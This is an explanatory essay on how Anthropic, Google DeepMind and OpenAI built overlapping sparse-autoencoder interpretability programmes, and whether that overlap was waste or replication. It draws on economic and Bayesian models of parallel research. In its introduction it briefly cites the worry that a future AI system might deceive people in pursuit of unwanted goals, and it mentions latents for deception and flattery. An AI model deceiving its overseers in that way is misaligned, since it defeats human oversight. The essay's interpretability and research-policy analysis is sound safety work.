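# Duplicated effort and independent replication in AI laboratories' parallel safety research

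## What counts as duplication and what counts as replication

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are rival companies that build large language models, the systems behind the chatbots Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Their safety researchers often work on the same problem at about the same time. The best-known case began in October 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had broken down the internal states of a small Anthropic model into thousands of pieces, many of which a person could name. They used a form of dictionary learning, which describes each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenAI had applied the same idea to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind to its Gemma 2 models by August 2024, so within a year all three companies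 had built programmes with much the same purpose and much the same tool.

Rebuilding a competitor's interpretability tool can be seen as waste, because the researcher who does it is not spending that time on a problem nobody has touched. Anthropic's researchers called mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, "a small field" (though a growing one) when they advertised jobs in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about safety work that companies keep to themselves, lists "duplicated research leading to wasted effort" among the harms.

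Others see overlapping work as confirmation. A few weeks before Anthropic's paper, a team outside the big companies had published a very similar one, and a member of that team later wrote, in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, that the overlap was "serving as a form of replication". There are good reasons to want replication. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) cites six projects that tried to repeat 190 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences, of which 90 held up. That figure does not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to be cautious about any result that only one team has found.

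Complaints about wasted effort seem to come mostly from people outside the laboratories, while researchers tend to be pleased when they discover that someone else has had their idea. This impression comes from a few essays and posts, and many people hold both views, depending on the project.

### What the companies were building

A developer can read everything a language model writes and still not know how the model arrived at it. Many models print step-by-step reasoning before an answer, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other organisations, cites several studies reporting that this reasoning is an imperfect guide to the process behind the answer. Safety researchers therefore want to look inside the models. They hope to watch a running model for signs of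 dangerous reasoning, change its behaviour by editing its internals, and predict what it will do in untested situations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the paper from outside the big companies, describes the worry behind much of this work, which is that a future system might deceive people in pursuit of goals those people do not want.

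For each piece of text, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the list had 512 entries, one per neuron. Most neurons do not stand for a single thing; one in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to something a human can name. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the neurons.

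The leading explanation for this mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with its own combination of neurons. In a layer with only two neurons, every activation can be drawn as a point on a flat sheet of paper. Two features can be represented by directions at right angles, which don't interfere with each other. Three features can be represented by arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the activation lies along its arrow, so it's clear which feature it is. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the activation looks the same as if none were present. So superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time.

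Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it may not fully explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found such neurons even in models they had trained so that superposition was impossible.

### The sparse autoencoder and the linear probe

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small network with two parts, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from the model they want to study. The encoder takes an activation, x, and computes a strength for each of its units, setting any negative result to zero. These units are the latents. There are usually far more of them than there are numbers in the activation: the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. The decoder holds one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent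 and adds up the results, usually with a constant offset, to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, where c₁ to cₘ are the strengths of the m latents and α sets the penalty's weight. A high α leaves most latents at zero but may lose information, while a low α gives a good copy but uses so many latents at once that they are hard for a person to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of the decoder's directions, since the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

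Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be one humans can read, but they have to check that separately. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a simple number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Cunningham and colleagues used a score from OpenAI. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A latent described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, while one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55.

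Another check is to put the copy back into the model in place of the original activation and see how much worse the model gets. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Sharkey and colleagues report a drop in performance of 10 percent when the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text from one task, and 40 percent when they had trained it on the full range of text. A latent, then, is a candidate for a feature. It may match one, match part of one, or match nothing in particular. (Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which rather assumes the answer.)

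The linear probe is an older and simpler tool than the sparse autoencoder. A researcher collects texts, labels each one, for example as honest or deceptive, and records the activations that the model computes for them. The probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about honesty. Sharkey and colleagues point to two weaknesses. A researcher has to choose a concept and label good examples of it first, so a probe cannot discover unexpected concepts. A probe also detects only correlations, so it may find information that the model never uses to produce its output. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, which is a large part of the case for it. Where labels exist, though, the probe is the obvious baseline, the simpler method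 that a new one has to outperform to be worth using.

### Ways in which one study can repeat another

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for repeated studies. *Direct replication*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, gives no single definition and recommends describing the relevant differences between two studies instead of arguing over how exact the copy is. Telling the later cases apart still requires some terms.

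A direct replication repeats a study with the same method to see whether the result recurs. Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts had suggested that nerves send signals chemically, but Nosek and Errington recall that physiologists repeated it and failed to get his result.

A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different method, model or dataset. For example, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested the claim that sparse autoencoders yield readable features. It used a design that limits the number of active latents directly, without the penalty in the formula above.

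A reimplementation rebuilds a published method from its description, with new code. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did this soon after Anthropic's paper appeared, and he shared his training code and some trained autoencoders in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. The categories overlap, and his work was also a direct replication. Bricken and colleagues had reported that in very wide autoencoders most latents hardly ever fired and had no obvious meaning. Nanda noticed that the encoder directions of these latents were nearly identical. Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic credited him with the observation when they returned to the problem in a research note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread.

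In a simultaneous discovery, two teams reach the same result at about the same time without either copying the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who published in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues, who published that October, are an example.

The last kind is repetition by a team that doesn't know the work has already been done. Suppose a company finds a way to block some class of attack and keeps it secret, and a competitor then spends six months finding it again. This differs from simultaneous discovery because the answer already existed, and the second team could have read it if the first had published. It also adds the least confidence in the finding, because nobody can compare the two results. Outsiders seldom learn that it has happened, so its extent is hard to estimate.

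Nosek and Errington would object to some of this, because they think the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is irrelevant at best. They propose that a study replicates an earlier claim only if any outcome would count as evidence about it, so that success raises confidence in the claim and failure lowers it. Many so-called conceptual replications meet only the first requirement, because when they fail, people blame the new conditions and go on believing the original claim.

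This is a demanding test for the three companies' programmes. If OpenAI's autoencoder had produced gibberish on GPT-4, researchers probably wouldn't have lost much faith in what Anthropic found in a single-layer model. They would have blamed the size of the model or the training recipe. By this standard, much of the parallel work tested how far the method extends, which is worth knowing but provides weaker support than the word "replication" suggests.

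The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from newly gathered data. Outsiders cannot reproduce a company's study of a closed model such as GPT-4 in that strict sense, because they have neither the model nor its activations. The 2019 report also considers a heavy focus on replicating individual studies an inefficient way to make knowledge reliable, and often prefers reviews of all the evidence on a question.

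### What two teams may share

Agreement between two teams is stronger evidence when they have less in common, because anything they share might have produced the agreement by itself. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and working for different companies is only one part of it.

The two results in the simultaneous discovery of 2023 were separate, but the idea behind them had a common source. The member of Cunningham's team who welcomed the discovery as a replication also wrote that both teams had followed the lead of an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others, though he did not know how directly Anthropic had drawn on it. Bricken and colleagues describe such reports as independent investigations "in response to" an earlier Anthropic paper on superposition.

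People also move between groups. By January 2025 Hoagy Cunningham had co-written a note on dictionary learning in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists Jeffrey Wu, an author of OpenAI's paper, as an employee of Anthropic. Researchers also share advice without changing jobs. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* came out of a training programme where the mentors were Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both of whom the review lists at Google DeepMind. Its author also thanks Anthropic for tips that made the training faster. These moves and exchanges speed up the work, but they also spread the same habits and the same sense of what a good result looks like.

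Shared code passes on its bugs to everyone who runs it. A shared model makes results easy to compare, but a finding may be a quirk of that model. Shared data can leave several teams with the same blind spot. Sharkey and colleagues describe autoencoders trained on the general text used to build language models. These mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had them. Ten teams using the first kind of data could have agreed that no such latent existed. Cunningham's team and Anthropic's studied different models, but both used the Pile, a public collection of text.

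A common measure of success is harder to judge. If several teams use the same automatic score, and the language model behind it is bad at spotting certain patterns, they will all misjudge the same latents. But without a common measure, their results can't be compared. Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem in a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread. One paper had compared the readability of a new design with that of standard autoencoders, while OpenAI's paper had compared only different settings of its own design.

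Rival companies can also share incentives without communicating. Each looks better if its tool appears to show how its model works, and separate staff and code offer little protection against an error that everyone has a reason to overlook. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that fair comparisons with other methods, on tasks that weren't hand-picked, are still uncommon.

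A second team should not necessarily change as much as it can. If it changes everything and succeeds, the confirmation is strong, but if it fails, any one of the differences could be to blame. The physiologists who could not repeat Loewi's result had changed very little. They used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently from those of the winter frogs he had used, and nobody worked out until much later that the season mattered.

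## When a second team is worth its cost

A second team can solve a problem the first team fails to solve, or it can check whether the first team's answer is right. Economists have mostly studied how teams find solutions, while philosophers of science have studied both finding and checking them. The models in the older work show what the value of another team depends on, though they are far simpler than any real laboratory and were not about AI companies.

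### Looking for an answer

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) traces complaints about duplicated research to the 1820s, when followers of the French social reformer Saint-Simon regretted that isolated scientists risked repeating others' experiments. By Merton's day, American funders had an information exchange meant to help them avoid paying for the same work twice.

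The sociologist Merton thought that avoiding duplication is a sensible rule that people wrongly apply to scientific discovery. When several scientists make the same discovery, historians can't tell how many of them were needed. They usually know only about the people who succeeded, not how many others tried and failed or how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. If a funder cuts the field to a single grant, the discovery may not happen at all. Merton accepted that duplication can be wasteful on routine problems, which any scientist can solve with serious work. He also pointed out that scientists sometimes overlook a published finding until somebody makes it again, so a repeated discovery has a better chance of being noticed.

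Merton's argument relies on known cases of multiple discovery, such as the roughly 150 that two sociologists listed in 1922. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that such lists show only that multiple discovery can happen. Merton admitted that he had "barely" formulated the practical problem of how to calculate the right amount of redundancy.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, had already attempted part of that calculation for the RAND Corporation, which was studying how the US Air Force developed weapons. He concluded that parallel projects could be most efficient in the early, cheap stages of development. The case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when nobody knew which design was best, and when a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*,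 added that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to succeed.

Nelson was thinking of a single customer who could compare the projects and stop the weaker ones before they became expensive. Nobody has that power over Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The value of a second team depends heavily on whether it would fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each team has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, and that two solutions are worth no more than one. If the chances are independent, both teams fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The second team therefore raises the chance of at least one success by 0.21, from 0.3 to 0.51.

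Now suppose that both teams use the same approach, and that there is only a 0.5 chance that the approach is sound. Each team succeeds with probability 0.6 if it is sound and cannot succeed otherwise. Each team alone still has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42, so the second team adds only 0.12.

The second team could instead take up a neglected project that would be worth just as much if it succeeded, but has only a 0.15 chance of success. This is a worse use of its time than an independent attempt at the original problem, which would add 0.21 to the chance of solving it, but a better one than another attempt with the shared approach, which would add 0.12. If each team's overall chance of success stays at 0.3, the neglected project and the shared approach are equally good when the shared approach has a 0.6 chance of being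 sound. A third team would add 0.147 if the teams' chances were independent, about the same as the neglected project, but less than 0.05 if all three used the shared approach.

A team that deliberately tries something different can do better still. If the second team picks an approach that is sound exactly when the first team's approach is not, it adds the full 0.3. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, and the figure for a neglected project would be mostly a guess.

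### Why competitors choose similar projects

Companies and academics are not paid according to how much they add to the overall chance of success. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two competing research teams that each choose a project. The more similar the projects are, the more correlated their results, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. Under these conditions, the teams choose projects that are too similar. If one team chose a less similar project, the chance that one would succeed where the other fails would rise. Some of the benefit would go to the competitor, so a team that cares only about its own reward has too little incentive to make that choice.

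Suppose that in the discovery example, two successful teams split the credit equally. With the shared approach, the second team succeeds alone with probability 0.12 and both succeed with probability 0.18, so its expected share of the credit is 0.12 + 0.18/2 = 0.21. With an unrelated approach that has a 0.24 chance of success, it would succeed alone with probability 0.168 and together with its competitor with probability 0.072, so its expected share would be 0.168 + 0.072/2 = 0.204. The second team therefore stays with the shared approach, although the unrelated one would have added 0.168 to the chance of a solution instead of 0.12.

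Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative, and it depends on the winner taking nearly all of the reward. That assumption is reasonable for patents and for credit for scientific discoveries. It is probably less true of AI safety, where a company can earn considerable respect for a careful second paper on a larger model. Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that a repeated discovery has no value, but a footnote exempts independent confirmation, which they call "a different matter altogether".

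Other economists have also worried about too much overlap. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to argue that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competing firms may duplicate more than is useful. Growth economists call the tendency of extra researchers to duplicate one another's work the "stepping on toes" effect. Charles Jones and others model it by making the flow of new ideas proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below one. If that power is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as many ideas. The usual reply is that researchers also help one another, because each discovery can make later ones easier, and the same models include a separate term for this. The power is an average for a whole economy, so it's a poor guide to whether two particular teams are wasting their time.

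Races may affect the quality of research as well as the choice of project. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins, because their field has standard measures of quality. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and researchers finished those structures faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among groups that had less to gain from being first. Getting results sooner also has some value, and later teams can redo a rushed result, though this takes more research time.

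### Dividing researchers between methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher asked how a community should divide its researchers when one method looks better than another. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography has the better odds, so each chemist, reasoning alone, chooses it. If crystallography doesn't work on this molecule, they all fail.

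In one version of his model, n researchers using method i find the answer with probability

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ (1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Each new researcher adds less than the one before. If there are N researchers altogether, the community does best when the number using method 1 is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

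and everyone else uses method 2. Even when method 1 is better, the community should split as long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. In words, it should put everyone on one method only if that method is far ahead, or if there are few researchers, or if extra people make little difference.

Take ten researchers, with k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3 (again, made-up numbers). If all ten use the better method, their chance of finding the answer is 0.52. If seven use it and three use the other, the chance is 0.59.

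Kitcher then replaced the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a less promising method can be attractive because fewer people are using it. With the same numbers, only one researcher would leave the popular method, and the community's chance of success would be about 0.56. Competition does better than ten researchers who ignore what the others are doing, as Kitcher suggested it might, but it still leaves too many people on the popular method, as Dasgupta and Maskin would expect.

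This mechanism can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people, because one person who switches to it achieves very little. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Managers at a large AI company are well placed to do this if they want to.

Kitcher assumes that researchers have at least a rough idea of each method's chances, and he simplifies the algebra by supposing that the two methods cannot both work. His assumption that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect" is a bigger problem for interpretability. It did not hold for Bricken and colleagues, who found no satisfactory numerical measure of whether a sparse autoencoder was working.

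Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule, arguing that it benefits society by distributing effort among research programmes, and that it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, replies that this defence makes strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If many first results are wrong, a second study is valuable, but the priority rule discourages scientists from doing one.

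### Checking an answer

Suppose a team has published a claim and another team is considering testing it. The numbers here are also illustrative. Before any study, the claim has a 0.5 chance of being true. A study with a sound measure gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The measure has a 0.15 chance of being faulty, and a faulty measure gives a positive result whether or not the claim is true.

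If the claim is true, the first study comes out positive with probability 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.83. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32. The claim started at even odds, so by Bayes's rule its probability after one positive result is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.32), or about 0.72.

A second team now repeats the study with the same measure, so any fault in the measure affects both teams. The probability that both get a positive result is therefore 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.8² = 0.694 if the claim is true, and 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2² = 0.184 if it is false. Two positive results raise the claim's probability only to 0.694 / (0.694 + 0.184), or about 0.79.

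If the second team uses an unrelated measure with its own 0.15 chance of being faulty, the probabilities multiply. Two positives have a probability of 0.83² = 0.689 if the claim is true and 0.32² = 0.102 if it is false, so the claim has about a 0.87 probability of being true.

| Positive studies | All with the same measure | Each with an unrelated measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
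| 3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The third positive with the same measure slightly lowers the probability that the claim is true, from 0.790 to 0.789 before rounding. Even if the claim is true, a sound measure would give three positives in a row only about half the time, so an unbroken run begins to suggest that the measure is faulty.

A negative result from a second study can also change a decision. Suppose a company will adopt a safety technique if the claim behind it is more likely true than false. After one positive study, it would go ahead. A negative result from a second study with the same measure would return the claim's probability to 0.5, leaving the company undecided at worst. A negative result with an unrelated measure, which has a 0.31 chance of occurring, would lower the probability to 0.39, and the company would drop the technique. The value of this check then depends on how harmful it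 would be to rely on a technique that doesn't work.

All this supports the common view that varied evidence is stronger, but there are exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* models ways of testing a hypothesis with instruments that may be unreliable. In a companion paper, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that a hypothesis sometimes receives more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. In their model, unreliable instruments give random results, so if one instrument gives the same result twice, that is some evidence that it is reliable, which makes both results more believable. Matching results from two separate instruments don't support each instrument's reliability in the same way.

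For example, suppose that an instrument has a 0.3 chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise gives a positive result at random one time in five. Two positives from the same instrument raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.92, while one positive from each of two such instruments raises it to 0.91. The difference is small, but it shows that varying the instrument doesn't always strengthen the evidence.

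Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replied that unreliable sources may be biased instead of random. Variety is then better again, as in the table. Claveau and Grenier report that when sources can be partly independent, exceptions still arise in this model, but only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. Bias seems the more realistic assumption for AI research, since a badly designed scoring program will usually make the same mistake every time anyone runs it. Whether teams working on sparse autoencoders have shared such faults is an empirical question.

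### How much teams should tell each other

Two teams can also become less independent by reading each other's results. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), Zollman used a computer simulation to argue that groups of scientists are sometimes more reliable when their members know less about each other's experiments.

His model can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work half the time, and the new one has a success rate of 0.501. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, nobody collects any more data on it and the group stays with the worse drug. This can happen when all the doctors share their results with each other, because a run of bad luck with the new drug can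 persuade the whole group to abandon it at once. If the doctors instead form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, a few of them are more likely to keep trying the new drug, and their results can eventually win the others back. This makes the ring more reliable, but the group takes longer to reach agreement.

Zollman (2009) used peptic ulcer research as his historical example. Scientists gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and later had to return to it. According to the standard account, which *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines, they gave up mainly because one large study by a prominent gastroenterologist suggested that the human stomach contained no bacteria.

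This is a weak argument for secretive companies, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* when they reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option had a success rate of 0.51, and it had disappeared by 0.525. In larger groups, isolation improved accuracy less and slowed the group much more. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always reached it but took 1,977.

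Isolation helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the options. Parts of interpretability seem to fit that description, although Rosenstock and colleagues warn that models like these match real communities only loosely. They also point out that when good data are scarce, it is better to have some researchers keep working on the less popular option, or to demand more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. Neither requires anyone to hide results, so a company that wants to protect unusual ideas could publish its findings and still pay a few people to work on unpopular approaches.

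### When a company needs its own team

The two worked examples count only solutions and correct beliefs, and leave out what the second team learns by doing the work. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), argued that a firm's research produces new knowledge and also helps the firm recognise, understand and use knowledge from outside, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A published method rarely includes every failed setting and every judgement behind it, so engineers who have rebuilt it will have a better idea of when to trust it, even if they discover nothing new.

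This is a good reason for a company to employ people who can follow a competitor's work closely, but it doesn't obviously justify a whole parallel programme. A few researchers might be enough to rebuild the main result and find out where it fails. The company could also hire someone from the original team or ask that team for help, though competitors may have reasons to refuse.

Work also overlaps because only the company that built a closed model has access to its activations. If OpenAI wants to examine its own unpublished model, it cannot use an autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude. Someone with access, usually an OpenAI employee, has to train another. The two companies' results are about different models, and each company is responsible for the safety of its own, though the research may look the same from outside.

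Companies' lack of access to each other's models explains why they duplicate the last stage of safety research better than it explains why they duplicate the earlier stages. Researchers can invent and compare methods on open models, whose internals anyone can download, and share the code. Each company would then have to repeat only the training and testing on its own systems. Companies could also let outside researchers work on closed models under agreed conditions. These steps would reduce duplication but not end it, because a method that works on a small open model may fail on a much larger closed one and would still need to be tested there.

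## The sparse autoencoder programmes at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2023, nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that the public used. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. had both studied small models. Cunningham et al. had some reason for optimism, because training an autoencoder took orders of magnitude less computing power than training the language model. Within a year, all three companies had tried the method on much larger models.

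The original sparsity penalty had side effects, and between April and July 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three designs that avoided them. Those designs, and the companies' checks on one another's work, are the best evidence that the extra teams were worthwhile.

### Two faults in the original design

The original penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths, called the L1 norm. Researchers really want to limit the number of active latents, called L0, but they can't easily train on that number. Training works by small adjustments, and a small change to a latent's strength hardly ever changes how many latents are active. It does change the sum of the strengths, so researchers used that sum instead.

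The stand-in causes shrinkage, which means that the autoencoder reports strengths that are too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with an autoencoder that has a single latent. Suppose that the right strength is 1 and the penalty's weight is also 1. Training then tries to minimise

(1 − c)² + c

where c is the strength that the autoencoder reports. The correct answer, c = 1, gives a total of 1. But c = 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is lower, so training settles on half the true strength. In this simple case, with a true strength of s and a penalty weight of α, the best value is s − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α = 1, a latent that should be at 10 ends up at 9.5, while one that should be at 0.4 switches off altogether.

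The other fault is that many latents stop firing during training. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Dead latents use computing power but contribute nothing.

Anthropic had dealt with dead latents by resampling, restarting them at intervals with fresh values. In January 2024 it proposed "ghost grads", an extra training term meant to revive them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this proposal for a progress update in April. Ghost grads did worse than resampling until the team multiplied the term by the proportion of latents that were dead, which made it competitive. The team also tried some training tips that Anthropic had published in February, and adopted only one, an optimiser setting.

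This was close to a direct replication, with a partly negative result. It may not have saved anyone much work, though, because Anthropic was already revising its advice. A March note on the Transformer Circuits Thread described the earlier changes as improvements "at the time". In April Anthropic published a new recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because less than 1 percent of its latents now died. The recipe also let the decoder's directions vary in length, and multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its direction when computing the penalty. Anthropic thought this was its most important change. It still listed shrinkage as something to improve.

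### Gated autoencoders

Google DeepMind published a remedy for shrinkage the same month. In the gated design, the encoder computes a gate for each latent, which determines whether the latent is active, and a separate estimate of the latent's strength. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not push the strength estimate downwards.

A gate that is either on or off, like a count, gives training no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to the gate's value before the encoder converts it to on or off. They also added a term that rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation from these values alone, so that the gate learns to detect the latents that are needed. This term increased the computation in each training step by 50 percent, so they gave the standard autoencoders 50 percent more latents to keep the comparison fair.

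The team tested the design on three models, the largest being Google's Gemma 7B. Gated autoencoders typically needed half as many active latents to produce a copy of similar quality. In a small blind study, human raters found the two designs' latents about equally readable, but the results didn't establish whether one design was better.

Wright and Sharkey had already suggested an easier remedy, scaling the strengths back up after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that shrinkage can also distort the directions an autoencoder learns, which rescaling doesn't fix.

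### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published on 21 May, described three autoencoders trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic then offered to the public. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and their reconstructions of the activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance.

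One latent in the largest autoencoder fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Other latents responded to security flaws in code, deception or flattery. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these latents, because a model that represents the concept of lying does not necessarily lie.

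*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a researcher whose team had worked on dictionary learning in 2023, called Anthropic's sparse autoencoder design "almost identical" to what both teams had been using eight months earlier. The post also objected to labels such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". The researcher estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that this label fitted less than 10 percent of the times the latent fired. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that weak activity often concerned other San Francisco landmarks, but pointed out that strong activity has the most influence on what the model does. Both points seem right, since the label is reasonable when the latent fires strongly but misleading when it barely fires.

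Dead latents had also returned, making up about 2 percent of the smallest autoencoder, 35 percent of the middle one and 65 percent of the largest. In April Anthropic had reported reaching "single digit millions" of latents "without issues", but on smaller models. A company that tests a recipe only on small models can therefore badly misjudge how it will work on a large one.

### GPT-4 and the TopK design

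OpenAI's paper followed in June. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents for each token, setting the rest to zero. They took this idea, which they called TopK, from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. If the encoder computes 3.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4 for four latents, the original design keeps the three positive values, while TopK with k = 2 keeps only 3.0 and 1.2. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error, so it no longer penalises strong latents, and researchers can choose the number of active latents in advance instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it.

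OpenAI's researchers also reduced the share of dead latents, which reached up to 90 percent in their tests without countermeasures. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic's April recipe had done. They also added a loss term, a variant of ghost grads, that trained the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. When they trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, only 7 percent of the latents died. That left about 15 million working latents, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's autoencoder, which was twice the size. The two companies studied different models, so the recipe may not explain all of the difference.

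Gao and colleagues discussed measurement more than the other teams did. Earlier papers had scored the copy's effect on the model's performance on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros counts as 0 percent and a perfect copy as 100. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on that scale. But replacing activations with zeros makes a model perform very badly, so even a poor copy gets a high score. If a model's prediction error is normally 2 and rises to 12 with zeros, a copy that raises it to 2.2 scores 98 percent. OpenAI preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that performed only as well as GPT-4 did with the copy in place. This was about 10 percent of what GPT-4 had needed.

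Gao and colleagues also criticised the automatic score that OpenAI had introduced in 2023, because it gives too little weight to false alarms. For example, the description "stop" scored highly for a latent that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". As alternatives, they tested whether single latents could sort texts in 61 labelled datasets, whether short text patterns could predict when a latent would fire, and whether removing one latent affected only a few of the model's possible next tokens. Results on these measures mostly improved as autoencoders grew, but they acknowledged that many latents, especially in GPT-4, fired on texts with no single obvious theme.

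### Anthropic checks the new designs

By June 2024 two other companies had each proposed and tested a new sparse autoencoder design. That month, in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers trained both designs on an Anthropic model and compared them with the standard one. They confirmed that both reconstructed the model's activations much more accurately for a given number of active latents, and that the two performed about equally well. The researchers had spent less effort tuning the new designs than the standard one, which makes the improvement more convincing.

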